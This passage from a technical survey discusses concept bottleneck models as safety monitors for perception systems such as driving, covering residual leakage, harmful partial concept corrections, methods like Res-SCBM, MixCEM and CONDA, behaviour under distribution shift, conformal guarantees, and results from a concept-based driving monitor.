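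The drawback for a monitor is that part of each alarm no longer has a name. In an invented example with a linear predictor, the named concepts contribute −1.5 to the alarm score and the residual contributes 2.5. The total of 1.0 corresponds to an alarm probability of 0.73, while the concepts alone would have given 0.18. The operator sees a dry road, no pedestrian and a large contribution labelled "unnamed". That contribution may come from a cable or from a harmless shadow, and the operator cannot find out which by correcting the named concepts. If the predictor is not linear, the division into named and unnamed contributions is also only approximate.

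A residual can also make corrections to the concept scores less effective. If the residual already carries enough information to predict the answer, the predictor tends to rely little on the concept scores, so changing them has little effect.

### Passing corrections on to the residual

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to keep corrections effective by linking the residual to the concepts. Their model, Res-SCBM, predicts a joint normal distribution over the raw concept scores and 20 residual variables. For each input, it estimates the mean of every variable and the covariances, which describe how the variables move together. When someone corrects a concept, the model updates the residual accordingly. With one concept and one residual variable, the new residual mean is

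μ′<sub>r</sub> = μ<sub>r</sub> + (σ<sub>cr</sub>/σ<sub>c</sub>²)(*z*<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>c</sub>),

where *z*<sub>c</sub> is the corrected concept score, μ<sub>c</sub> and σ<sub>c</sub>² are the concept's predicted mean and variance, and σ<sub>cr</sub> is its covariance with the residual. Suppose "wet road" has a mean of −1 and a variance of 2, the residual has a mean of −0.5, and their covariance is 1. An operator marks the road as wet, which sets the concept score to 3. The residual mean rises by (1/2) × 4 = 2, to 1.5.

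Training also includes Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss for fully corrected concepts. Here the model updates the residual before computing it.

Marcou and colleagues tested the model on the bird photographs and on AwA2, a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They used the full concept lists, then cut the bird list from 112 concepts to 22 and the animal list from 85 to nine. The nine were black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. The table gives accuracy before any corrections, averaged over three training runs.

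| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Strict bottleneck, rounded concepts | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Strict bottleneck, linked concepts | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
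| Linear classifier given true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

With the full concept lists, the strict bottlenecks are about as accurate as the black box or slightly better. With only nine animal concepts, they lose about 24 percentage points, and Res-SCBM recovers almost all of that loss. Its 91.8% accuracy is also well above the 76.2% that a linear classifier gets from the true values of the nine concepts, so many of its correct answers must depend on the unnamed variables. A monitor with a similar gap would raise the alarms it had missed, but its named concepts mostly wouldn't explain them.

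The bird results are harder to interpret. The true values of the 22 attributes are enough for 84.9% accuracy, so much of the strict bottlenecks' loss comes from misread attributes. However, these values are species-wide labels, so they may not match a given photograph. Res-SCBM's lead over the black box on the shorter list may also partly reflect a smaller black box, because Marcou and colleagues tied the width of the black box's hidden layer to the number of concepts.

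Correcting concepts still improved Res-SCBM's accuracy, which rose above 90% when the experimenters corrected all 22 bird attributes, higher than the linear classifier reached with the true attributes alone. Res-SCBM also did better than the concept embedding model when they corrected only a few attributes. The extra loss mattered most when the residual was large. With 500 residual variables, correcting concepts hardly changed the accuracy unless the model was trained with the loss, in which case corrections helped about as much as they had with 20 variables.

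The update works only if the model has learned a substantial covariance between the concept and the residual for the given input, and Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not have learned one. They leave interpreting the residual variables to future work.

### When a true correction makes the output worse

Operators rarely have time to check every concept, so a monitor has to behave well when someone corrects only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts *S* as the resulting change in average loss:

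harm(*S*) = *R*<sub>S</sub> − *R*<sub>∅</sub>.

Here *R*<sub>S</sub> is the average loss after replacing the scores in *S* with their true values, and *R*<sub>∅</sub> is the average loss without corrections. A positive value means the corrections made the model worse.

A small driving example illustrates their proof that this can happen. A monitor's risk score adds 1 for a pedestrian and 3 for black ice. The concept list includes "pedestrian" but not ice. The residual stores a single bit, which is 1 if the pedestrian score and the presence of ice differ and 0 if they agree. The predictor combines this bit with the pedestrian score to work out whether there is ice. Suppose the road is icy and the network reports a pedestrian who isn't there.

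| | Pedestrian score | Residual bit | Ice, as decoded | Risk output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 1 | 0 | yes | 4 |
| After the correction | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |

The true risk is 3, so the original output of 4 was slightly too high, an error on the safe side. Removing the false pedestrian also removes the ice, and the output falls to 0.

Verghese and colleagues can make the harm arbitrarily large by giving the unnamed hazard enough weight. Their construction satisfies the localisation condition for benign leakage exactly and the sufficiency condition arbitrarily closely, so these conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. Espinosa Zarlenga, who also worked on this study, had already cautioned that the outcome depends on the predictor as well as the concept scores.

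Their explanation is that a predictor learns from concept scores and residuals computed from the same image, so correcting a score while leaving the residual unchanged can create a combination that never occurred in training. The same can happen with a complete list of concepts if an operator corrects only one of two that normally go together.

The proof shows only that harm is possible, so Verghese and colleagues also measured how often it occurs. They began with artificial data, adapting a division into known and unknown concepts from *Concept frustration* (2026). Each model had five named concepts, but the answer also depended on between two and 15 unnamed ones. They tried all 120 orders of correcting the five concepts. For models without special training, 84% of the orders passed through a state worse than no correction. Harmful orders were more common when the answer depended more on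 the unnamed concepts.

The experiment on bird photographs used 80 lists of 50 concepts each and 512 random correction orders. In ordinary residual models, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. When models were trained with the loss for fully corrected concepts, correcting all 50 lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state before every concept was corrected.

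Their remedy is a second penalty, which applies whenever one more correction increases the loss:

max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it).

During training, the method picks a random set of already corrected concepts and one more to correct, then computes this penalty. The penalty can change the residual and the predictor but not the concept scores, so training cannot reduce the penalty by distorting the concepts. With both losses, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the average worst increase in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%.

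The 91.2% share counts any rise in the average loss, and most of the rises were small. But a monitor's average loss can hide a few frames in which a correction cancels a vital alarm, as in the ice example. The training also assumes that people correct concepts in random order, whereas operators will probably start with those that seem most relevant to the alarm. Res-SCBM addresses the same cause by changing the residual along with the concept, but its published results give average accuracy as corrections accumulate, so they don't show how many correction orders pass through a harmful state.

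### Smaller sets that preserve a model's answers

A concept list can also be too long for anyone to check. In *ReCBM*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) look for smaller sets by using relations between concepts. Their model learns which concepts tend to occur together, which imply others and which exclude each other. It also estimates how uncertain each concept score is, and uses the reliable scores to revise the doubtful ones.

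To find a smaller set, the method ranks concepts by how strongly they affect the answer and how hard they are to infer from the rest. It keeps the scores of the highest-ranked concepts, marks all others as unknown and has the model reconstruct them. A set is sufficient if the model predicts both the concepts and the final answer at least as well as it does with the full list. The method takes the smallest group of top-ranked concepts that passes this test and then tries to remove more concepts from it.

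| Data | Full list | Sufficient set | Set that keeps 90% of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 112 | 99 | 64 |
| White blood cells | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Artificial login records | 12 | 12 | 8 |

The number of concepts falls only modestly if the model may not lose any performance. Sets for a single class are much smaller. For 166 of the 200 bird species, the method found sufficient sets averaging 8.4 concepts. Given the true values of these concepts, the model separated each species from the rest with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two groups) of 97.4%. The login records are the closest of the three to a monitoring task. Recognising a "credential anomaly" took eight of the 12 concepts, and recognising a "device or location anomaly" took all 12.

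"Sufficient" here means that a smaller set of concepts matches the performance of the same model with its full list. If no concept on that list describes a hanging cable, every smaller set will miss cables too and still pass the test. With the 90% sets, the lost tenth of performance could also include every case of a rare hazard. Reconstruction also assumes that concepts combine in the usual way, but hazards are often unusual combinations.

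Operators can also use the uncertainty estimates when they notice that a score is unreliable but don't know the right value. Sui and colleagues reversed half of the predicted concepts, then marked a growing share of the wrong ones as unreliable without supplying the true values. Concept accuracy and task accuracy both rose as they marked more.

Stammer and colleagues shorten the list of concepts separately for each input. Their bottleneck processes concepts in a fixed order and stops once its confidence in an answer is high enough. That suits a classifier, but a monitor that reached high confidence in "safe" after five concepts would never check a hazard concept placed sixth.

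### Adding concepts after deployment

When an incident reveals a missing concept, engineers can add it to the list. The new concept needs a score and also a weight in the alarm rule. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses an additional network to generate the weight from a numerical representation of the concept's name, so engineers can add a concept or replace the whole list without retraining the entire model. The model adapted to concepts it had not seen before after one pass through the training data. Engineers can also define the new concept with reference images, as in the robot monitor described earlier.

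Models that learn new classes over time can also accumulate duplicate concepts. The method in *CI-CBM* (2026) asks a language model for concepts whenever new classes arrive, but adds only those whose wording differs enough from concepts already on the list. This nearly halved the final number of concepts. It also makes explanations easier to read, because near-identical concepts would otherwise split one contribution across several entries.

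The other difficulty is that a new concept may also matter for old classes, whose images may no longer be available. *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps statistics of the old images and uses them to compute how new concepts should count for the old classes. If the concept scores stay fixed, this gives the same training loss as using all the images again. A monitor needs something similar to use "hanging cable" alongside its existing hazard concepts without disturbing their alarms.

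These methods start when someone supplies a new class or concept, but a missed hazard has no label, so an engineer has to notice it first. Any margin or threshold set from held-out cases also needs recalculating after the concept list changes.

Longer lists bring more errors as well. Skirzyński and colleagues illustrate this with a model that checks Sudoku boards against 27 rules, each of which is a concept. If each concept is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the model rejects a valid board with probability

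1 − (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>,

where *m* is the number of concepts. With an error rate of 1%, it rejects 24% of valid boards. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that raises an alarm whenever any hazard concept is present. With 100 such concepts and a 1% false-positive rate for each, it would flag 63% of safe scenes.

### Three policies for an unexplained case

No practical list of concepts will cover every hazard, so a builder has to decide what the monitor should do when an input may be dangerous but no listed concept captures the danger.

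| Policy | Result for an unlisted hazard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Usually no alarm | Strict bottlenecks on birds and animals |
| Let the residual decide | Possibly an alarm, with a partly unnamed reason | Residual models on the same images |
| Raise a separate alarm | Possibly an alarm marked "no concept explains this" | Apparently untested in this form |

Marcou and colleagues compare strict bottlenecks, which ignore unlisted information, with models that let a residual use it to decide. On the short concept lists, the strict bottlenecks lose up to 24 points of accuracy, and the residual recovers most of that loss. These figures are averages over classes of birds and animals, so they don't show how many rare hazards a residual would catch.

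Of the methods that have been tested, abstention is the closest to a separate alarm. The automated checker of Skirzyński and colleagues gives no answer when its predicted probability is close to 0.5, and has a person verify the most informative concepts. This helps with uncertain concepts, but a missing concept may cause no uncertainty. In the cable example, every score indicates a normal road with high confidence, so the checker would not abstain.

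The visual branch of CONVAD, the factory inspection system, resembles a separate alarm in another way. But CONVAD merges its two branches into one score, so the combined results don't show how a separate alarm would perform.

A separate alarm would need a black-box detector running beside the concept monitor. Suppose that in the road example this detector catches 56 of the 80 cable frames and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 99,000 safe frames, or 495. Recall rises from 92% to 97.6%. The concept monitor's 920 alarms still come with complete reasons, and the operator receives another 551 alarms marked as unexplained, about one in ten of them justified. A residual could produce the same alarms, but it would mix them with the others, and a concept correction might cancel some of them. Keeping them separate also gives engineers a set of cases to search for the missing concept.

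## How concept monitors behave when inputs change

Builders choose a monitor's concepts, weights and thresholds using data collected before deployment. After deployment, the inputs may differ from that data because of fog, a new city or a different camera. This difference is called a distribution shift. It can make a concept monitor fail in several ways, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Three failures under distribution shift

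A change in inputs can make the concept scores wrong. Suppose a driving monitor gives "pedestrian ahead" a score of 0.9 in clear weather. In fog, the score for a pedestrian at the same distance drops to 0.1, and the monitor raises no alarm. Someone who can still see the pedestrian can correct the score and restore the alarm.

Concept scores can stay accurate while their relationship to danger changes. A monitor trained on streets with a 30 km/h limit learns that "vehicle within 20 metres" is usually harmless, but on a motorway the same gap is dangerous. Fixing this requires changing the concept's weight in the alarm rule or adding a concept for speed. An operator can't fix it by correcting the concept's score, because the score is already right.

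A monitor's unnamed channel, such as a residual path, can become unreliable. Sensor noise may push its values outside those seen in training, causing the predictor to compute a wrong alarm. The operator sees nothing to correct because the concept scores are still right.

A single change in the weather can cause all three failures, so an engineer can't tell from a drop in accuracy which part to repair. Attackers can also cause the first failure on purpose. Sinha and Zhang describe attacks that slightly alter an image to remove a concept from a model's scores, add one, or do both, without changing the final prediction. Such an attack on a monitor would not change whether it raises an alarm, but would make its stated reason false.

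### Leakage poisoning

If a shift affects only the concept scores, a person can in principle repair the damage by correcting them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested whether this works on unfamiliar inputs and found that in many recent models it largely doesn't. They call the cause leakage poisoning. It develops as follows:

1. The concept list is incomplete, so the model learns to pass extra information about the image to the predictor, through a residual path or through concept embeddings.
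2. On an unfamiliar image, this extra information takes values unlike those in training.
3. A person corrects the concepts, but the extra information stays. In a residual model, the correction doesn't touch the residual. In a concept embedding model, the network computes two vectors per concept from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". The correction selects the right vector, but the network has computed that vector from the same unfamiliar image.
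4. The predictor receives correct concepts mixed with corrupted information, and its answer can still be wrong.

In an invented example of this effect, a monitor with a linear predictor computes its alarm score as 4 times the "pedestrian ahead" score, plus the residual, minus 2. The residual lies between −1 and 1 on familiar images, but noise has pushed it to −6. When an operator sets the pedestrian score to 1, the alarm score is 4 − 6 − 2 = −4, so the alarm probability is only 2%. Without the residual, the score would be 2 and the probability 88%. Verghese and colleagues found that some corrections were harmful even on familiar data, for a related reason. The residual also stayed fixed there while the concepts changed.

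A plain bottleneck isn't vulnerable to this, because a correction replaces a score with a fixed number such as 0 or 1. Once someone has corrected every concept, no information from the image reaches the predictor.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the effect on bird and animal photographs with full and shortened concept lists, celebrity faces with six concepts, and CIFAR-10 photographs with 143 machine-labelled concepts. Their main shift was "salt and pepper" noise, which changed up to 10% of an image's colour values to the maximum or minimum. The table gives accuracy on the bird photographs with all 112 concepts. The two "post-hoc" models add concept vectors to a finished network, and only one of them has a residual.

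| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 71.0% | 98.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 69.0% | 83.5% | 3.8% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with residual | 71.8% | 88.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

The last two rows are the most direct comparison. With every concept corrected, the residual raises the result by nearly five percentage points on clean images and lowers it by more than 33 on noisy ones. The second figure is imprecise because the residual model's result had a standard deviation of about ten points across training runs, but the loss is far larger than that variation.

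The plain bottleneck scores 98.0% on both clean and noisy images because the predictor no longer uses the image once a person has supplied the correct values for all 112 attributes, which are nearly enough to identify a species. A runtime monitor works without corrections most of the time, and without them the plain bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71.0% on clean images to 14.4% on noisy ones. Having no residual kept the corrections effective under noise, but it did not protect the concept scores.

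### MixCEM: reducing the leak when concepts are uncertain

Removing the unnamed channel lowers accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed MixCEM to use the channel on familiar inputs and reduce its influence on unfamiliar ones. The design relies on their observation that concept predictions were much less certain on noisy images than on clean ones.

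MixCEM represents each concept by two global vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", which are the same for every image. To each it adds a residual vector computed from the current image, multiplied by one minus the entropy of the concept prediction:

*c*<sub>i</sub><sup>±</sup> = *c̄*<sub>i</sub><sup>±</sup> + (1 − *H*(*p̂*<sub>i</sub>)) *r*<sub>i</sub><sup>±</sup>(*x*).

Here *c̄*<sub>i</sub><sup>±</sup> are the two global vectors, *r*<sub>i</sub><sup>±</sup>(*x*) are the two residuals, and *p̂*<sub>i</sub> is the predicted probability that the concept is present. The entropy in bits is

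*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

For a probability of 0.95, the entropy is 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29, so 71% of the residual gets through. At 0.8, only 28% gets through. At 0.5, the entropy is 1, so none does.

The model then mixes the two vectors in proportion to the predicted probability. A correction sets the probability to 1 or 0 in this step, which selects one of the vectors. If the network's prediction of the concept was uncertain, the selected vector is close to its global value, and the correction works much as it would in a plain bottleneck.

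MixCEM is vulnerable when it predicts a concept confidently on an unfamiliar image. Suppose the global value for "pedestrian present" is 2 and noise has pushed the residual to −6. At a probability of 0.5, the residual has no weight and the result is 2, as intended. At 0.95, the residual has a weight of 0.71, so the result is 2 − 0.71 × 6, or about −2.3, and most of the corruption remains. After training, MixCEM adjusts its probabilities to match how often each concept is present, but it does this on validation data, which don't show whether the probabilities remain reliable after a shift.

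Training also prepares the predictor to work without the residuals by dropping them at random and adding a loss for wrong answers when the predictor receives only the true concepts and the global vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga later described this loss as similar to the one he proposed for fully corrected concepts, which is meant to make leakage benign. But his loss leaves the unnamed information in place, so it doesn't train a model to work when that information becomes unreliable.

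On clean images, MixCEM was about as accurate as a concept embedding model. With the shortened bird list, MixCEM reached 74.5%, the concept embedding model 74.4% and a plain bottleneck 56.5%. With the shortened animal list, the figures were 88.7%, 90.1% and 76.3%. On noisy animal photographs with the short list, corrections raised MixCEM's accuracy by up to about 48 percentage points more than they raised the concept embedding model's. On images shrunk to a quarter of their size, the difference was up to about 20 points.

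MixCEM's advantage also appeared when the images came from a different source. The models were trained to judge whether 11 handwritten digits added up to more than a quarter of the maximum possible sum, with five of the digits as concepts, and then were tested on photographed house numbers. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUROC was about 0.31 higher than the concept embedding model's, but only 0.03 higher than a probabilistic bottleneck's.

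Without corrections, MixCEM helped much less. When noise affected 5% of the colour values in the bird photographs, its accuracy with the short list was 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model. Both models scored above 74% on clean images, so the gate doesn't make an unattended monitor reliable.

In one experiment, each bird species had a typical background in training and a different one in testing. Plain and probabilistic bottlenecks were more accurate than MixCEM when the models had the full concept list and nobody corrected them. MixCEM did best with the short list.

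Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for corrections. After someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that receives only those corrected values. A model that fails this test would be more accurate if it ignored the image. They estimated the standard with a small neural network. On noisy images, MixCEM usually met it, except on CIFAR-10 and in part of the face test. Both data sets have unreliable concept labels.

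Closing the residual path can also make a safety monitor miss a hazard. If only that path could respond to a cable hanging across the road, fog that made the concepts uncertain would close the path, and the monitor would miss the cable. Engineers could reduce this risk by treating a closed gate as a reason to raise an alarm.

### CONDA: adapting a bottleneck without new labels

MixCEM doesn't learn anything from the new conditions. In *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) proposed CONDA, which adjusts a bottleneck during use from unlabelled inputs. It works on a large pretrained network such as CLIP, which stays fixed. If φ(*x*) stands for that network's output, the adapted model is

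*f*(*x*) = *WC*φ(*x*) + *b* + *W̃C̃*φ(*x*) + *b̃*.

The rows of *C* are the concept vectors, and *W* and *b* turn the concept scores into class scores. The terms with a tilde belong to a second, residual bottleneck. CONDA adapts the parts in order, and each step addresses a different failure:

- **Concept-score alignment** changes *C*. It corrects for shifts such as blur, which alter the scores although the concepts in the scene are the same.
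- **Linear probing adaptation** changes *W* and *b*. It corrects the weights when concepts occur in new combinations, such as a waterbird photographed on land.
- **The residual concept bottleneck** adds new concept vectors *C̃* with their own weights. It is meant for information that the original list lacks.

The alignment step compares new scores with a stored mean and variance for each class. Suppose "leg" scores have a mean of 5 for pedestrians and 1 for other objects, both with a variance of 1. In fog, a pedestrian scores 3.5, so its squared distance is 2.25 from the pedestrian mean and 6.25 from the mean for other objects. The step minimises the logarithm of the ratio of these squared distances, here log(2.25/6.25) = −1.0. Turning the "leg" vector so that this pedestrian scores 4.5 lowers the value to log(0.25/12.25) = −3.9. With several concepts, the distance also accounts for how their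 scores vary together. A penalty keeps the new vectors close to the old ones.

All three steps require a class label for each image, but the new images are unlabelled. CONDA runs two black-box classifiers built on the same pretrained network and uses the more confident prediction as each image's label. One classifier compares images with class names without any training for the task, and the other is a linear classifier trained on the original data.

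The table gives accuracy after the shift, averaged over classes. For concept models, each cell shows this accuracy before and after adaptation. The first two kinds use named concepts, from a general list or from GPT-3. The third, from Yeh and colleagues, learns its concepts by maximising accuracy and doesn't start from names.

| Data and shift | Class names only | Linear classifier | General concept list | GPT-3 concepts | Learned concepts |
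|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 66.7% | 84.1% | 82.6 → 84.4% | 81.2 → 84.6% | 89.8 → 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 51.9% | 55.3% | 51.5 → 53.9% | 52.2 → 54.8% | 72.3 → 70.8% |
| Waterbirds, changed backgrounds | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0 → 60.7% | 46.2 → 62.7% | 45.0 → 61.1% |
| Metashift, changed surroundings | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5 → 93.7% | 83.7 → 93.9% | 90.5 → 93.8% |
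| Camelyon17, tissue from other hospitals | 84.6% | 93.7% | 89.7 → 91.2% | 91.8 → 93.2% | 95.0 → 92.5% |

Before adaptation, both models with named concepts were less accurate than the linear black-box classifier in four of the five tests, so using named concepts did not generally protect against shift. The worst case was Waterbirds, where the accuracy of the model with the general concept list fell from 97.8% on the original data to 32.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. This suggests that the model relied on the background instead of the bird.

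Adaptation recovered much of the loss, and every model with named concepts ended within 2.5 points of the better black-box classifier. In all three cases where adaptation lowered average accuracy, the concept model was more accurate before adaptation than both classifiers that supplied its labels. CONDA therefore seems to keep a readable model about as accurate as an existing black box when conditions change, but it can't be expected to catch hazards that the black box misses.

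On corrupted images, alignment alone was more accurate than all three steps together. When backgrounds changed, adjusting only the weights did about as well as all three steps, or better. An engineer who knows which failure has occurred can therefore use fewer steps.

A monitor would face risks that these image tests don't measure. If the black boxes label an unnoticed hazard "safe", CONDA will train the monitor to ignore similar hazards, and these changes carry over from one batch to the next. Alignment assumes that the classes stay about as common as before, but hazards may become more common in a new environment. Changing a vector called "leg" may also change what it responds to. Choi and colleagues automatically generate captions for the adapted and added vectors, but people would have to check them, as they would other machine-made names.

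### Using concepts to detect a shift

A rise in the uncertainty that MixCEM uses may alert an operator to a shift. If ten concepts each have a probability of 0.95 and three drop to 0.5, the average entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.50 bits. A monitor could raise an alarm when the average passes a threshold and list the uncertain concepts so the operator knows where to start looking. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues showed that entropies are distributed differently on clean and noisy bird images, which supports the idea but doesn't give a detection rate.

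Concept-based models could also reject unfamiliar inputs. GlanceNets, a 2022 design, includes a module that discards them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues left GlanceNets out of their comparison because it offers no way to continue with corrections once an input is discarded. This matters less for a monitor, which can pass the input to a person.

Another line of work uses concepts to explain the alarms of an existing black-box detector. In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-Of-Distribution Detectors* (2023), Choi and colleagues learned a set of concepts from the watched network's activations and judged the set by two standards. Detection completeness works like the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, but measures how much of the detector's performance the concept scores preserve instead of the classifier's. Separability measures how far apart familiar and unfamiliar inputs lie in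 their concept scores. A set could do well on both standards and still be hard to name, since the method finds the concepts without human labels.

Later work has moved towards checking the representation itself. The runway detector of Valentin and colleagues, for instance, raises an alarm when too little of the expected content is active in the network. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared whole patterns of activation in two standard image networks. They averaged the activations for 100 images of a class and scaled the result to sum to 1, which gave a "blueprint" *Q*. For a new image with the scaled pattern *P*, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

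*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *P*(*k*) log(*P*(*k*)/*Q*(*k*)).

With three neurons and a blueprint of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), an image with the same pattern has a divergence of 0, and an image with (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has a divergence of 0.2 log(0.4) + 0.5 log(2.5) = 0.27. When the blueprint came from photographs of Indian roads, photographs of Turkish roads consistently diverged from it more than other photographs of Indian roads did. An engineer could run this check before deploying a monitor in a new country.

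The same measure hardly distinguished standing cats from sleeping ones. Ponde and colleagues suggest that the networks never had to separate poses in training. A driving network might likewise fail to distinguish a person walking from a person lying in the road. The measure also summarises all the neurons at once, so the operator can't tell from a high value which property of the scene has changed.

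Builders can look for some weaknesses before inputs change. *ConceptScope* (2025) describes a test that groups existing test images by concept strength. A concept counts as strong in an image if its activation is above the average for training images of the same class. Comparing accuracy between the groups shows, for example, whether a model recognises pedestrians less often when little pavement is in view. The test needs no new data, but it covers only concepts and combinations already in the test set.

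All these methods respond to changes in the inputs or activations. If camera images look the same on a city street and a fast road, none of the methods will show that a 20-metre gap that was safe on the street is dangerous on the fast road. Detecting a change in how concepts relate to danger requires collecting outcomes, such as braking events and near misses, and comparing them with past alarms.

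### What a conformal guarantee still promises

The conformal margins described earlier assume that a new case comes from the same mix as the calibration cases. After a shift, the remaining guarantee depends on how common the new conditions are. Suppose a monitor has a 90% guarantee, its calibration episodes were all in clear weather, and 30% of new episodes are in fog. The guarantee still covers the clear episodes but not the foggy ones, so the bound holds in at least 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of all episodes.

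For any shift, the probability that the bound holds is at least

1 − α − δ,

where α is the accepted chance of error and δ is the total variation distance between the old and new conditions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the bound holds at least 60% of the time. Builders rarely know δ, and they can't measure it reliably for something as complex as camera images.

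The driving monitor of Hoxha and colleagues is especially vulnerable to input changes because it uses one margin for every rule. If fog makes its network overestimate distances by more than that margin, every rule that uses those distances can fail at once.

Several variants of conformal calibration allow for a shift, but each replaces the original assumption with another. The first variant weights the calibration cases to match the new conditions. Suppose 90 of 100 calibration episodes are clear, with error scores of at most 0.5, and ten are foggy, with scores of 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.5. For 90% coverage, the usual rule sets the margin at the 91st smallest score, which is 0.6. If half of the new episodes are foggy, this margin covers the clear half and about a tenth of the foggy half, or 55% in total. Weighting counts each clear episode 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times and each foggy one 0.5/0.1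 = 5 times, which raises the margin to 1.4. This restores the guarantee if the builder knows the new proportions and errors in the new fog resemble those in the old. Weighting can't help with conditions that never occurred in calibration.

A second variant widens the margin to cover every shift up to a chosen size. To keep a 90% guarantee for any shift δ up to 0.05, the builder calibrates for 95%. A δ of 0.1 would require calibrating for 100%, which no finite margin from held-out cases can guarantee. With a 90% target, this method therefore works only if less than a tenth of cases come from entirely new conditions.

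The third variant adjusts the error level during use:

α<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> + γ(α − *e*<sub>t</sub>).

Here *e*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 0.10 and γ = 0.05, one failure lowers the level from 0.10 to 0.055, which widens the next margin, and each success raises it by 0.005. This method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but the monitor must receive the true value soon after each bound, for example by checking a camera-based distance against a range sensor. It controls only the long-run average failure rate, so a large share of the failures may occur in the first minutes of fog.

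Combining a guarantee with CONDA would be difficult because CONDA changes the concept vectors with every batch. The margin would have to be recalculated each time from labelled cases, which CONDA is designed not to need.

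## Evidence from driving

In 2023, Keser and colleagues tested their driving monitor on photographs and on the mistakes of two existing object detectors. The monitor uses ten concepts: head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and license plate for cars. Three network layers turn the concept scores into an object class, which the monitor compares with the class the detector chose.

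Those three layers are harder to check by hand than the simple average in the earlier example. Keser and colleagues also used joint training, which makes concept leakage possible, and they published no test for leakage.

### Fog, noise and a colour-invariant filter

On clean images, the concept scores were right 91 to 95% of the time. To test the monitor in bad conditions, Keser and colleagues altered the test images in nine ways, all at medium severity. They compared a plain bottleneck with one that has a colour-invariant filter in front. The filter is a trainable edge detector that turns each colour crop into a single-channel picture of its edges, which changes little with the lighting. The table gives the accuracy of the predicted class for five of the ten conditions (clean images and the nine alterations).

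| Images | Person, plain | Person, filter | Car, plain | Car, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Changed brightness | 33.9% | 85.7% | 64.9% | 88.8% |
| Fog | 34.6% | 84.7% | 69.4% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 34.3% | 65.5% | 42.1% | 74.6% |
| Snow | 35.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 77.9% |

The filter lowers accuracy by one or two percentage points on clean images and prevents most of the loss on altered ones. The plain model's accuracy on people stayed between 33% and 35% under all nine alterations, although brighter light hides far less than snow does. The model may therefore have given a default answer for any unfamiliar image. The published figures for altered images cover only the final class, so they don't show whether the ten concept scores were still right.

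### Catching a detector's mistakes

The monitoring tests used the version with the filter. In one test, the monitor looked for objects hallucinated by the detector YOLOv5, meaning boxes that YOLOv5 labelled "person" or "car" but that overlapped no labelled object of that class. The photographs came from MS COCO, a general image collection. The monitor had learned its concepts from a different collection and received no further training.

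Keser and colleagues tested the monitor on KITTI, a collection of recorded street scenes, using a detector called SqueezeDet and a broader definition of error that included badly placed boxes. They also tried fine-tuning the monitor. They labeled each box that SqueezeDet drew on about 3,700 training images as correct or false, then trained the monitor further on the image crops from those boxes.

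| Test | Object | Fine-tuned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, MS COCO | Person | No | 20% | 4% |
| Hallucinations, MS COCO | Car | No | 26% | 12% |
| All false detections, KITTI | Pedestrian | No | 83% | 1% |
| All false detections, KITTI | Pedestrian | Yes | 72% | 95% |
| All false detections, KITTI | Car | No | 96% | 7% |
| All false detections, KITTI | Car | Yes | 81% | 56% |

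Without fine-tuning, the monitor missed nearly everything. On MS COCO, faulty reference labels explain part of this failure. Keser and colleagues examined more than 50 of the missed "hallucinations" and found that most involved missing, inaccurate or inconsistent labels. In such cases the detector had found a real person, and the monitor was right not to flag the detection. The true recall is probably higher than the measured 4%, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

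Badly placed boxes are a harder problem for a monitor that sees only the crop. If a box contains half a person, the monitor may not be able to tell whether the box is in the wrong place or a tree is hiding the other half.

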